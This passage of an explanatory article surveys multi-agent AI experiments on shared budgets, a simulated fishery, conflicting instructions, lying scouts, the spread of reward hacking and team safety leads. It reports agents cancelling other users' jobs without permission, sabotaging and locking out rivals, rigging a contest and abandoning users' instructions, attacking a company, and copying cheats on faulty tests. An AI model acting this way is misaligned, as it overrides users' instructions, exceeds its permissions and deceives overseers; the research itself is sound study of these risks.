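The coordinator did better than the messaging teams in every setting. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result in the budget setting, against 30% for teams with messages and 7% for teams without. In the software release, it achieved 92%, against 81% for teams with messages. In each joint order, one user made a particular request, such as having only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as teams did. Messages did not help Opus 5 teams in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes. Those teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them.

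In an invented example, four jobs each need 40 units from a shared budget of 100. A coordinator could finish two of them. If four agents each start their own user's job and split the budget equally, every job stops at 25 units and none is finished. A fair draw to choose two jobs would give each user an even chance of a finished job, but someone has to organise it and two agents have to leave their users' jobs undone. In the real experiment, larger teams did worse, and their low scores were especially strongly associated with spending on unfinished work.

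Many agents also did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than runs without interference, so a high total score can hide the fact that a user's job was cancelled.

In the joint orders, the request often arrived too late. Teammates nearly always sent it to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, but when failed cases were rerun without changes, they still honoured it in 45.5%, by chance alone.

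In the clinic, telling every agent to book urgent patients for the same day and to act on information from any caller raised the success rate with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator might also have improved with the same instructions. But rivals may not trust a single coordinator with all their priorities, and its mistakes would affect everyone.

Sometimes the agents only need to spread out. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested whether giving each agent a different number would help them do this. Groups of nine agents based on a model called Sol completed an average of 7.25 out of eight jobs when their numbers differed, 6.00 when they had no numbers and 5.12 when they all had the same number. Agents based on another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number they had.

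### A shared fishery

A resource that regrows adds another difficulty, because whatever agents take now reduces what they can take later. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the fishery collapses if fewer than five tons are left.

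The agents can catch ten tons each a month, 50 in total, indefinitely. If each catches 12 instead, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. After the next month's catch, 20 remain and grow to 40, which is too little for each agent to catch 12 again. This is a social dilemma because an agent that takes two extra tons keeps all of them but bears only part of the later loss.

The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for a full year in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios. Most of the 15 models never did. Communication reduced overuse by 21%, but adding a newcomer that pursued only its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate to 33.3%.

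These models are old, but newer ones still struggle. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models on a harsher version, in which each agent needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if it ran short. With plenty of fish, 52.5% of groups lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. The figure rose to 75% when agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them. That improvement may be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant once Rehm allowed for the number of comparisons.

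In another version, the lake shrank until it could yield only 28 units a round, enough for four of the five agents, so without savings some harm was unavoidable. Only 2.5% of groups with laws avoided starvation, and no groups without laws did. Agents often proposed removing a member, but the group usually voted against it. When Rehm replayed votes on one of these proposed laws, it passed 8% of the time if voters could see who would be removed immediately, and 55% if the removal would happen only in a later crisis.

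A reserve of 100 units should have made removal unnecessary, because a shortfall of seven units a round adds up to at most 84 over 12 rounds. As with the gaps between cars, preparing in advance eliminated the dilemma, but most groups failed to take advantage of the reserve, and only 27.5% avoided starvation.

### Incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested three agents whose instructions could not all be carried out. Each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. All three ran on the same model, and each run lasted four hours.

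The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. With every model tested, they began to sabotage one another, for example by locking rivals out or disguising their own programs. Anthropic classified 120 runs per model by outcome. In a settlement by force, one agent shut out the others. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up, and in a truce, all three agreed on how to end the conflict.

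With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. The more capable models were not always peaceful, though. The 98% includes some runs in which one Mythos 5 agent locked out the others before reversing this and agreeing to a truce.

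A truce can also fail the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the software performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. Any choice of language would have disappointed two of the three users, but none of them had agreed to a contest or its rules. In many other truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, which was better because it returned the decision to people.

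The experiment let agents lock one another out. Ordinary access limits would probably have prevented the worst of the fighting, but they would not have resolved the disagreement over which language to use.

### One liar or one witness

Agents also have to decide whose reports to believe. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that scouts might lie. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%.

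The opposite problem is that a group can fail to use facts that only one agent has. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents also had facts that should have changed the decision. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Across 400 runs per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17–36% with other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

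If each agent had voted by tossing a coin, the better option would have won at least three of the four votes in about 31% of runs (5/16). The weaker models therefore did about as well after discussion as coin tosses would have, or worse.

Making agents more suspicious would help them deal with the liar but make the group decision worse. In both tests, one source may disagree with all the others, but that source is probably the liar in the first test and may have the fact that matters in the second. No fixed level of suspicion therefore works well in both. Suppose an agent hears 100 claims that nobody else confirms, and 60 of them are false because a liar is present. The agent makes 60 mistakes if it believes them all and 40 if it rejects them all. If everyone is honest, it makes no mistakes by believing them all and 100 by rejecting them all.

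An agent needs some reason to trust one source more than another. It could track how often each source's reports have matched the others. In a single discussion it has no such record, but it can ask a dissenter what fact their opinion rests on and check whether anything contradicts that fact. Connected cars have a similar problem with warnings about things out of sight. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams tended to average the views of experts and non-experts, which wasted expertise but made the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead.

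Sharing the facts may not be enough either. In some clinic scenarios, information about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book such a patient in time, at least one agent eventually had all the facts about the urgency.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another, as well as bad information. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same.

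*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, meant writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

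Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents also cheated when they had no example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without it.

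Rejecting a cheat did surprisingly little to stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents that then saw one, 59 still cheated. No honest solution can pass the test, and a rejected cheat still shows agents how to pass it. At that rate, a rejected cheat seen by six teammates would lead to about two more (6 × 59/172 ≈ 2.1), so cheating could keep growing despite an almost perfect reviewer. This estimate is rough because some of the 59 might have cheated without an example. Removing rejected code from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test that.

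To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels, and one agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Something neighbours had in common, such as a problem that made them all more likely to cheat, may partly explain this difference. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence of influence. The task clearly mattered, because none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

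Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they saw was unlabeled, but 82% did if it was labeled "accepted". In the networks, warnings kept cheating at 12%, compared with 30% without them.

The results may not apply to every model or kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

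### Giving one agent responsibility for the whole

An honest agent in these experiments could warn its teammates but could not overrule the system that accepted their code. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to make teams act more safely, including giving one agent authority. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to detect at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

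No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Detecting 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445

A program that stayed within $1,000 could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. According to the instructions, every missed case would be fatal.

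Teams of one manager and eight programmers tended to accept more missed cases than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the detection rate of a team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. A single agent's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave, as is a team's behaviour on a different task.

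Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely to test the whole, notice that it missed patients, or fix it when they noticed.

The table gives estimates across five Claude models. The last column shows how much of each improvement came with more testing, noticing and fixing.

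| Arrangement | Sepsis cases detected, compared with an ordinary team | Share of improvement explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety specification | +15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | +31.8 points | 62% |

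The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole program and allowed to change anyone's code. The specification was a document about the safety of the whole system that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The specification seems to have made each agent more cautious, though it did not lead them to test more. Either measure alone gave uneven results across models, and using both was the most reliable approach in both tasks.

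Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Reviewers may have helped less reliably than the lead because they could only ask for changes to one part, whereas the lead could fix a problem wherever it arose. The last column is weaker evidence than the improvements because it relies on a language model's reading of the agents' transcripts.

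A lead also needs the right information. In the shared-budget simulations of Paliskara and colleagues, adding an agent that only directed the others improved results at every team size. But when this coordinator was told to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight did better without it. Letting only one agent place a joint order rescued 47% of failed Opus 5 runs, about the same as trying again, probably because that agent could still order before reading its messages. When agents work for different people or companies, nobody may have the authority to appoint a lead.
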